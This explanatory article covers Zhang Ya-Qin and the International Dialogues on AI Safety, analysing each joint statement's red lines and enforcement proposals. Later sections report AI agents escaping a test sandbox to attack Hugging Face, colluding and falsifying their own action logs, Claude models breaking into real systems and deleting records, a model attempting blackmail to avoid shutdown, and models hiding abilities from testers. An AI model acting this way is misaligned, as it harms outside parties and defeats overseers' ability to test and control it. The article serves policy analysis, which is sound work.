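# Zhang Ya-Qin and the International Dialogues on AI Safety

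## Who Zhang Ya-Qin is and what part he took in each meeting

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤, born 1966) is a Chinese-American computer scientist and former technology executive. He is one of the four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of closed meetings at which scientists from China and the West agree on joint statements about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He studied electronic engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China and earned a doctorate from George Washington University in 1989. According to his curriculum vitae, Tsinghua University's *张亚勤*, he then worked at the American industrial laboratories GTE and Sarnoff before joining Microsoft in 1999. There he directed Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing and chaired Microsoft China. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. In 2020 he founded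 Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), whose mission is to use AI to upgrade industry and advance society, according to a Tsinghua AIR brochure (2022). He keeps close ties to business. His official biography, Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, lists seats on the boards of four public companies and the chairmanship of the alliance behind Apollo, an open platform for self-driving cars.

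The other three founders made their careers mainly in universities. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. They and Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023, shortly before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. They wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments.

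### How IDAIS works

FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the first meeting, as its staff describe in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Its partners were the Ditchley Foundation, which lent its name and country house to the event, and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that now runs the series. The Forum began as a project within FAR.AI's legal and financial structure. FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the start of the Forum's independence to the second half of 2024, and its *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) announced that the separation was complete. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's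 board in a personal capacity.

The known funding comes from American foundations. Good Ventures reports two grants to the Safe AI Forum totalling $1,167,513, both recommended by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and both for general work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 specifically for the dialogues, according to its grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the IDAIS page on FAR.AI's website.

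However, people from those laboratories sign the statements. The organisers describe their guests only as leading scientists from around the world, so the signatures are the best guide to whom they invite. Most signatories are computer scientists and scholars of AI governance. Others include Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, who signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic, who signed in Venice. Former politicians, Singaporean government officials and the Forum's own staff have also signed.

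The meetings last two to four days. In Beijing, the participants discussed technical and governance issues on the first day and agreed on a statement at the end of it. On the second day, they presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Venice meeting followed much the same order, and policymakers, including former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their statement to Chinese officials and technology executives after the technical talks.

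### Terms used in the statements

The statements are mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest danger they describe is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misuse is a separate danger, in which an AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm.

A red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, such as copying itself without human approval. It would be too late to act once a system had crossed a red line, so the Venice statement adds early-warning thresholds. These are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line, and reaching one triggers stricter checks. One check is the safety case, a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to train further or release. Engineers in other safety-critical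 fields already write safety cases.

A model that could carry out most of the steps needed to copy itself to outside computers might be past the early-warning threshold without having crossed the red line. Its developer would then have to give the regulator a safety case before going further. A foreign government would have no reason to take that document on trust. Verification means methods that let outsiders, including other states, check that a safety claim is true.

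An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot undo the release, so checking the model after publication is too late.

### The record, meeting by meeting

The evidence for Zhang's part is strong for the first and latest meetings and weaker for those in between. For the first, at Ditchley Park, CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement and its list of signatories. Zhang's own institute also reported his role at the time, in English in Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) and more fully in Chinese. The latest meeting, in London, is covered by Yao's institute in Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS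 London Declaration* (2026) and by Zhang's in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) covers the Venice meeting.

The evidence for his signatures at the three middle meetings comes mainly from two web pages. FAR.AI's page about IDAIS marks, in each person's entry, the statements that person signed. An unofficial copy of the IDAIS website lists names separately under each statement. The copy is not authoritative in itself and is useful mainly for comparison.

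| Meeting | Date and place | Convened | Attended | Signed | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | 18–20 October 2023, Oxfordshire | Yes, with Bengio, Yao and Russell | Almost certainly | Yes | CHAI; Tsinghua AIR |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | No record of it | Unconfirmed | Yes | IDAIS page at FAR.AI |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | No record of it | Yes | Probably | Tsinghua AIR; IDAIS page at FAR.AI; against: unofficial copy of IDAIS site |
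| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | No record of it | Unknown | Probably | Unofficial copy of IDAIS site only |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | No record of it | Yes | Yes | Tsinghua AIR; Tsinghua IIIS |

Sources give different dates for the first meeting. The IDAIS page gives 31 October 2023, the day CHAI published the statement, but the participants had met on 18 to 20 October. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* wrongly places the meeting at Bletchley Park, the site of the government summit. More than 20 scientists and governance experts took part, and 19 people signed the statement, with Zhang listed fourth. No source states outright that he attended in person, but CHAI quotes him alongside the other three conveners in its account of the meeting, and AIR describes the four as gathering the participants there.

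Zhang was a convener only of that first meeting. The Safe AI Forum hosted the later ones with local partners. Captions under AIR's group photographs from Venice and London call the four men founders of the series (发起人), but this title does not describe a role they performed at those meetings. Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the summary of the Venice meeting that AIR republished in English, can mislead because it says Zhang and others "convened for the third" dialogue, which means only that they met.

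The Forum's partner in Beijing was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. An English news item from Tsinghua AIR that appears to describe this meeting names Bengio and Zhang HongJiang, the academy's founding chairman, as co-chairs. Zhang HongJiang is a different person from Zhang Ya-Qin. Both web pages list Zhang Ya-Qin among the Beijing signatories. FAR.AI's announcement does not name him among the participants, but it names only a handful of them, so it is unclear whether he attended.

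Zhang attended the Venice meeting, as AIR's report and several of its photographs show, but the sources disagree on whether he signed the statement. FAR.AI's page marks 33 people as signatories, while the unofficial copy has 31 names. The two missing people are Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who had both signed the previous two statements. Somebody may have left two names off the website, or FAR.AI may have marked two regular signatories by mistake. FAR.AI's page does seem to contain a mistake of that kind, since it marks McGurk as a signatory of the first statement, but his name is not among the 19 that CHAI published in 2023.

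Judging by the other evidence, Zhang probably signed the statement. The organisers' summary names him as one of four leading scientists at the meeting and describes a consensus statement "signed by the scientists". The news site Futurism also counted him as a signatory. It would be odd for a founder to attend, pose for the photographs, let his institute reprint the whole text under his name and still not sign. But neither web page is a list of signatories issued with the statement, like the one for Ditchley Park, and only such a list would show for certain whether he signed.

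It is unclear whether Zhang attended the Shanghai meeting and, to a lesser degree, whether he signed its statement. The unofficial copy lists him as a signatory. The organisers' summary doesn't include him among the eight prominent attendees it names, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell, but it also omits Bengio, another listed signatory. The marks on FAR.AI's page don't help, because only the former diplomat Fu Ying has one for Shanghai, and even Hinton, whom the summary names as an attendee, does not.

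Zhang's signature does not show that he attended the 2025 Shanghai meeting. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended that meeting but is not listed as a signatory. In Venice, Fu Ying and two other Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined the discussion remotely, and both web pages include them among the signatories. Zhang may have done something similar in 2025, or he may have been in Shanghai without the organisers naming him.

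Tsinghua IIIS names Zhang among the experts who signed the London meeting's declaration, and he stands in the front row of the group photograph beside the other three founders.

### What a signature shows

The organisers have published little about how the statements are drafted. IDAIS says the Venice statement was based on the discussions there, and Tsinghua IIIS reports that the participants in London "drafted and signed" theirs over three days. Neither says who writes the drafts or how the participants settle disagreements. The timetable suggests that somebody prepares a draft in advance, because the Venice statement contains more than a thousand words of fairly exact proposals for new institutions, and the participants discussed these proposals with policymakers on the second day. The organisers have not confirmed this. AIR presents the English versions of the Venice and London statements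 as the originals and the Chinese versions as official translations, so at least those two were finalised in English.

A signature is therefore evidence that Zhang agreed to a joint text, and signing was a choice, since AIR notes that only some of those at Ditchley Park signed. It is not evidence that he wrote any part of a statement or would word each clause the same way himself. It also does not bind his university, because the affiliations beside the names only identify the signatories, and the texts contain no promise by Tsinghua or any other employer. In CHAI's 2023 release, Zhang himself said that governments and companies should "invest heavily" in safety research, but gave no figure. In the joint statement, he and the other signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

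## Registration and red lines: the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements

The Ditchley Park statement is a short text that mostly lists what governments should do and ends with a request for research money. Its signatories were worried about misuse and, in future systems, loss of control. They said malicious users could already get round the safety filters on frontier AI and might soon use it to develop weapons of mass destruction. In the text that CHAI published, they concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

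### The Ditchley Park demands

The signatories first asked that anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability be required to register it, so that governments could see risks they were currently missing. The signatories did not say where the threshold should lie or how to measure capability. The requirement would also cover open-source copies and models derived from them. This makes it very broad, because many people may download and alter a popular model, and each of them would have to register.

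Governments would also monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers of frontier models would have to let independent auditors examine their information security and the safety of their models. They would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments, risk management policies and predictions of how a system would behave in outside tests and after release. The authorities could then compare the predictions with what happened. If a developer's predictions kept failing, its other assurances would be hard to believe.

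The statement also called for "clear red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy, and governments would cooperate to keep this possible. Developers of the most advanced models would have to show "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line. The Chinese text, which Tsinghua AIR printed with the English, is slightly stricter, because developers would have to prove this to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which is closer to a licence.

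However, the statement does not name any red lines, so the signatories had agreed on the penalty for crossing them before agreeing on what they were. The penalty would also be hard to enforce on open-source models, since a government could not reach copies on private computers.

The last demand was that leading developers spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and that government agencies fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Beijing signatories repeated the figure five months later and applied it to AI developers in general. Neither statement explains why it should be a third or defines safety research. The Ditchley Park signatories did describe the goals of such research, which include systems that follow their designers' intentions and withstand rare failures. But much ordinary product development has the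 same goals, so a company could get closer to a third by relabelling work it already does.

Some signatories asked for less when they spoke for themselves. In March 2024 Zhang HongJiang, who signed both statements, supported spending at least 10 or 15% on safety, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI. He pointed out that 95% of the nuclear power equipment industry's research and development spending goes to safety. According to the newsletter, Zhang Ya-Qin also called for less than a third.

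### The five Beijing red lines

The scientists who signed the Beijing statement in March 2024 supplied the missing list. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", whether it makes an exact copy or builds a new system that is at least as capable;
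- take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence";
- "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- have the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm";
- have the ability to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

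The line on deception protects the rest, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use if the model can hide them.

The enforcement plan again starts with registration, which the signatories wanted governments to introduce immediately. This time the threshold could be based on computing power as well as capability, and developers would have to register training runs as well as models. A government could therefore learn of a powerful model before it was finished, and would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The signatories did not repeat the Ditchley Park demand for the immediate shutdown of every copy.

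The plan's most concrete sanction is the loss of access to global markets. National regulators would adopt globally aligned rules, and each country's access would depend on an international audit of whether its rules met the standard. This would put pressure on governments as well as companies, since even a careful developer could lose foreign customers if its country's rules were weak. The signatories did not say who would carry out the audit.

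Developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the red lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. These standards are very different, since a proof could cover conditions that nobody had tested.

### How much rests on a few words

The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, leaves out all the qualifying words. In that version, the scientists want to prohibit systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording is easier to remember, but it would make a much harsher rule.

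The statement bans AI systems from "unduly" increasing their power. A ban on any increase would rule out ordinary products, because an AI assistant gains a little power whenever its owner gives it access to another account. But a ban on undue increases only works if somebody decides which increases are undue, and the statement contains no standard for that.

Whether a model helps "substantially" depends on who is using it and what it is compared with. The same answer might greatly help a beginner but add nothing to what a trained chemist already knows. It might also look like a large gain over a textbook but a small one over a rival model. The red line refers only to designing weapons, although making them may be harder. The reference to the two conventions may be meant to fill that gap, since they also prohibit production. However, the conventions bind states, and it is unclear how an AI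 system could violate one.

The word "consistently" allows a model to mislead its designers occasionally. Some allowance is necessary, because any complex system will sometimes surprise the people who built it. But a single successful deception could be enough if it came just before a release.

The exception for human approval may matter most, because the statement does not specify whose approval counts. Approval from a reckless developer or a criminal would satisfy it, as would a regulator's. But the text requires approval "and assistance", which, taken literally, rules out a system that could improve itself without human help, even if its owner approved.

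The red lines also differ in whether they cover a system's actions or its abilities. The ban on seeking power covers actions. The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception are worded in terms of what a system is "able to" do, so a model could cross them by having the ability, without doing any harm.

### AI-written code and the line on self-improvement

In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Some of this work goes into building the next Claude, and the red line covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater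 abilities".

These figures do not show that Claude has crossed the line as written. Engineers direct and review the code, and people supervise the research that Claude leads, so humans both approve the work and assist with it. The percentages are also a poor guide to whether the line has been crossed. A laboratory could let AI write all its code and stay within the line if people approved and helped with the work, but it could cross the line with a single unauthorised training run.

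It is less clear how long this answer will hold. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. That gives the company a reason to review code less closely. An engineer who accepts thousands of lines after a quick look has approved them in some sense, but perhaps not explicitly.

The words "able to" create a further difficulty, because they cover what a system can do even if people still approve every step. Anthropic believes that it is on a path where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction, and it treats full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as a separate scenario. But if Claude could already develop its successor alone, it would have crossed the line. The evidence doesn't show that it can. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal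 experiment in which Claude matched human researchers' judgement about the next step in a project 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. That is rapid progress, but on only one part of the job.

### The 2026 break-ins and the line on cyberattacks

The red line on cyberattacks was tested more directly in July 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes about 1,200 AI agents that communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

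The agents acted autonomously in any ordinary sense of the word. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to attack Hugging Face, and did not learn of the attack until about a week later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face described the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

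It is harder to say whether the attack caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Hugging Face initially reported that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no tampering with its public models. It later identified five affected customer datasets. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this number understates the reach of the intrusion, because the agents also got into an internal database and production clusters.

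The available cost estimate covers OpenAI's own investigation, not Hugging Face's losses. Forlini reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that experts valued the computing time at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may have taken it from its existing research budget. A bill of that size would be a serious loss for many companies but not for OpenAI, and the red line gives no figure for what counts as serious.

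The words "able to" favour reading the line as a limit on ability, not just on actual damage. On that stricter reading the models probably crossed it, since agents that can get into a company's production systems unaided could do serious damage there. If the line limits only actual damage, it is unclear whether they crossed it. Either reading would cover OpenAI's internal test, because the Beijing signatories wanted the lines to hold for "developed or deployed systems".

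The reading a regulator chose could have large consequences. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released to the public as a commercial product. If a regulator found that it had crossed a red line, the Ditchley Park rule would require shutting down every copy.

California's frontier AI law has a much higher threshold for reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The state's attorney general still sued the company in November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls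 OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Anthropic's models have behaved similarly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run without human intervention. One got harmful software onto 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database. Another realised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A third stopped once it understood that the systems were real.

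The line has no exception for mistakes, so whether the models crossed it does not depend on what they believed. Again, they clearly had the ability to attack real companies on their own, but it is uncertain whether stolen data and deleted records are equivalent to a serious financial loss. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. This is a problem for the Beijing plan, which relies on developers to prove that their systems are safe, because a developer could have offered such evidence in good faith and been wrong.

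The incidents are also relevant to the red line on deception, although neither company's models clearly crossed it. METR found that OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to fool an automated scoring system, not a regulator. Anthropic's case is closer to what the signatories described. The company said in July that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The models' stated reasons had therefore misled their designers for some weeks. The red line does not require intent to deceive, but it does require that models mislead "consistently", and one such episode is hardly enough to meet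 that condition.

### The case for broad wording

More precise wording might have prevented any agreement. The 24 people who signed in Beijing included Chinese and Western scientists, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs and British officials, and a dispute over one number could have led several of them not to sign. AI Safety in China argued at the time that the consensus could be a foundation for governments to agree on red lines and then write the tests and standards. On this view, the scientists only had to identify the dangers, and the exact definitions could come later.

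The signatories also called the list "non-exhaustive", promised to build on it at later meetings and asked for ways to measure the lines before there was a meaningful risk that a system would cross them. This was sensible because the field changes quickly, and any exact threshold chosen in March 2024 might have looked arbitrary two years later. The drawback is that vague commitments are easy to make. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance both signed, but according to the newsletter, the statement has no binding requirements and so did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measures.

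Simpler wording has its own problems. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of what AI systems must not do, and sets no minimum level of damage. The OpenAI and Anthropic models plainly did that. But companies also pay for authorised break-ins to find their own weaknesses, and a ban in those words would stop AI systems from doing this work unless it included an exception for human approval.

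## Proof, verification and misuse: the Venice, Shanghai and London statements

In Beijing, the scientists had agreed on red lines that AI systems must not cross. In Venice six months later, they concentrated on how to enforce those red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Venice statement is therefore mostly a plan for institutions, and it begins by arguing that countries should share them.

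### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good, such as clean air, if its provider cannot exclude anyone from the benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. AI safety partly fits this description. If one country keeps a dangerous AI system under control, every other country benefits, whether or not it helped to pay. Each country therefore has a reason to spend too little and leave the work to others, and the usual remedy is shared funding and common rules. But a company can keep its safety research secret. Some of that research also improves its products, which gives the company a reason to do the work but not to share it.

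The Ditchley Park signatories had already used the phrase in 2023 to argue for public and private investment in safety and for sharing the results widely. The Chinese version that Tsinghua AIR published then translated the phrase as 共同利益 ("common interest"), which loses the economic meaning. The official Chinese text of the Venice statement uses 公共产品, the usual term for a public good.

The Venice signatories also concluded from this that governments should treat AI safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition" over AI capabilities. This is hard in practice, because testing whether a model can attack a power grid requires knowing a good deal about how to attack one, and neither the US nor the Chinese government would readily share that knowledge.

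### The three Venice proposals

The Venice signatories proposed that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and that these authorities write a global contingency plan together. An international body would make sure that all countries adopted a minimum set of measures: model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger a response). Later the body could set standards for verification, and countries could enforce them on one another by restricting market access, as the Beijing signatories had proposed. In the long run, the Venice signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of any model that could cause a global catastrophe.

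They did not specify whether the international body would belong to the United Nations. The closest equivalent is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), which nine countries and the European Commission launched two months after the Venice meeting. But its members describe themselves as technical organisations, and China was not among the founders.

Under the safety assurance framework, a developer would regularly test each of its models for dangerous capabilities, and a model below the early-warning thresholds would need little more. For a model above a threshold, the developer would have to write a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For the most advanced systems, the safety case would also have to cover the developer's incentives and lines of responsibility. Independent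 auditors would then check the developer's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records.

Monitoring would continue after release, because a model may behave unpredictably once it interacts with many users and other AI systems. It could include automated assessments of the model's behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports on where critical systems rely on AI. Automatic checks would also confirm that the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if somebody used it in conditions the case did not cover.

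In the English text that Tsinghua AIR reprinted, the signatories said that states "should" require testing and independent audits, but said only that states "could" require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. Without that approval requirement, a developer could release a model even after an audit found serious problems with it.

The demand for a safety case is also stricter than the Beijing plan, which accepted rigorous testing as one form of evidence. In Venice the signatories wrote that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee that it is safe. However, they admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. Engineers can calculate the risk of a bridge collapsing because they know how steel fails. No comparable theory predicts how a frontier model will behave in an untested situation,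 so it is unclear what numbers a safety case would contain.

The thresholds are easier to put into practice, and Chinese researchers have already tried. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggested at a 2024 conference using yellow warning lines as well as red lines. A year later, his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with early-warning indicators for areas including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report checked 18 leading models against these indicators.

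The last Venice proposal was a series of global funds for research on safety and verification. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into them until they reached "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. This target is vaguer than the scientists' earlier request for a third of developers' research budgets, but the money would go to independent researchers.

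Part of it would pay for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. At first these methods would let a government confirm a developer's test results and see whether the precautions described in its safety case were in place. Later, governments might use them to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories listed three approaches: independent audits, software that logs what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for example, record how much computation it had done for a training run without revealing anything else about the model. The signatories wanted several countries to develop and stress-test these methods together, since a government is unlikely to trust a tool that only its rival has examined.

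### Shanghai and the evidence of deception

The Venice framework relies on tests to show when a model has passed a threshold. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists discussed AI systems that might deceive the people testing them. According to the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Shanghai statement includes examples and case studies of systems that already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, noted that earlier IDAIS statements had described the risks as largely in the future.

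Researchers had published several findings of this kind shortly before the meeting, although the summary does not identify the cases the signatories used. The Council on Foreign Relations describes some in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. In a safety test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, a model tried blackmail after learning that it would be shut down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model had tried to write self-spreading software and leave hidden notes for future versions of itself.

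Testers set up such situations to find out what a model might do, so the results are better evidence that models can deceive than that they often do. The signatories' warning goes further than this evidence. According to Gu's (2025) summary in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, they inferred from existing cases of deception that systems more intelligent than people might one day escape human control.

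Deception is already a problem for testing, however. The second International AI Safety Report, released in February 2026, warned that models can recognise tests and conceal their abilities, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026). An outside organisation that evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that same week, doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment, because the model could tell tests from real use. A model that hid its abilities could stay below an early-warning threshold, and its developer might never have to write a safety case.

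The Shanghai signatories called on developers to assure safety through rigorous evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They asked governments to agree on verifiable global red lines for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also called for research on AI systems that are safe by design.

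The demand for assurance mostly repeats the Venice statement. The Shanghai red lines seem narrower than those agreed in Beijing, several of which limit what a system is able to do. Concordia AI calls the Shanghai lines "behavioral". Outsiders can check behaviour more easily than hidden abilities, but they may discover a violation only after it happens. Safety by design would deal with deception more directly, since a developer would no longer have to rely on a final inspection to catch a deceptive model. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) links the idea to Zhang by name, but safety by design is a research goal that developers cannot yet follow as a rule.

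### London and the one-year forecast

By April 2026 the scientists were more worried about people misusing AI. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead. The signatories forecast that within a year non-state actors with "minimal capacity", including criminal groups and lone individuals, would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". They argued that frontier AI could already do in hours coding work that took expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They thought some damage was likely but that urgent action could keep it from becoming society-wide.

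The official Chinese translation differs from the English in a few places. It describes some damage as hard to avoid (难以避免), where the English has "likely". It also describes tens of millions of lives and hundreds of billions of dollars as at stake, where the English has millions of lives and trillions of dollars. These are probably translation errors, but they matter in a text meant to give both sides the same warning.

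The year ends in April 2027. So far there is better evidence of what the models can do than of who can use them that way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI can break into a real company without human direction. Dong (2026) writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled cyber tests. But a leading laboratory and a government institute ran these tests, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. Neither case shows that a criminal with little skill or money could do the same with a product on sale.

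Chinese officials and their guests have also acknowledged the danger. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), held in Shanghai in July, mentions potential threats from frontier AI to critical infrastructure. This shows they are concerned, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is coming true. The forecast will be hard to judge even in April 2027, because the signatories did not list the capabilities they meant. They gave shutting down a hospital as an example of an attack that once required well-resourced actors, but criminal gangs had already done that with ransomware years earlier.

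### What the London signatories wanted done

The signatories asked governments to urgently strengthen critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and to develop their own ability to test frontier models. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and its release might be delayed. A "legal compact" would set out these rules, because the signatories did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

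During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Developers of the most capable models would then check users' identities and monitor for misuse. Governments and companies would share signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders. For the longer term, the signatories recommended replacing old systems and rewriting software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

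They expected biological misuse to develop more slowly. They wrote that in two years, frontier AI had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols. The evidence about beginners was weaker, and by mid-2025 AI could help them with only "some steps" of laboratory work.

The biological measures combine controls on AI with controls on materials. Until broader defences mature, only vetted users would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets. Authorities would get early access to high-risk models under a tiered system, like the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The signatories also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids as an "immediate priority". Companies that make DNA to order would have to check whether a requested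 sequence could help to build a dangerous pathogen. This check would work regardless of which AI model the customer used.

Most AI controls do not work for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The signatories therefore considered delays before release particularly important for these models. For biology, they also recommended removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. They conceded that filtering was not a lasting solution on its own. Participants at a workshop that Concordia AI helped hold in Singapore likewise considered the risks of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

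The London signatories gave the US and China "in particular" a special responsibility for coordinating these efforts. The Ditchley Park signatories had referred only to "leading AI nations", and the Venice signatories had singled out no country.

### An example: an open-weight model that can hack

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron and plans to publish its weights. In a test, Heron finds an unknown flaw in hospital software, writes an attack and takes over a simulated hospital network without help.

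Under the Venice plan, the company would already have registered Heron with its national authority. The test result would probably put Heron above the early-warning threshold for the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, so the company would have to write a safety case and let independent auditors examine it. The government would have to require the audit and make sure somebody monitored Heron after release. It could also forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the safety case.

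The Venice statement does not mention open-weight models, but its rules would be very hard for Heron to meet. The safety case would have to cover every altered copy, including copies trained to ignore Heron's safeguards. The automatic shutdown would also fail, because anyone running Heron privately could remove it. The company could probably make a much better safety case for offering Heron as an online service and keeping the weights private.

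The London signatories addressed the problem more directly. If Heron passed the agreed cyber threshold, the company would have to test it and might have to delay its release. Meanwhile, the company would give hospitals and software makers early access, perhaps through a closed service, so they could repair the flaw. The government would need its own experts to test Heron, and would help protect hospitals and warn other countries of attacks.

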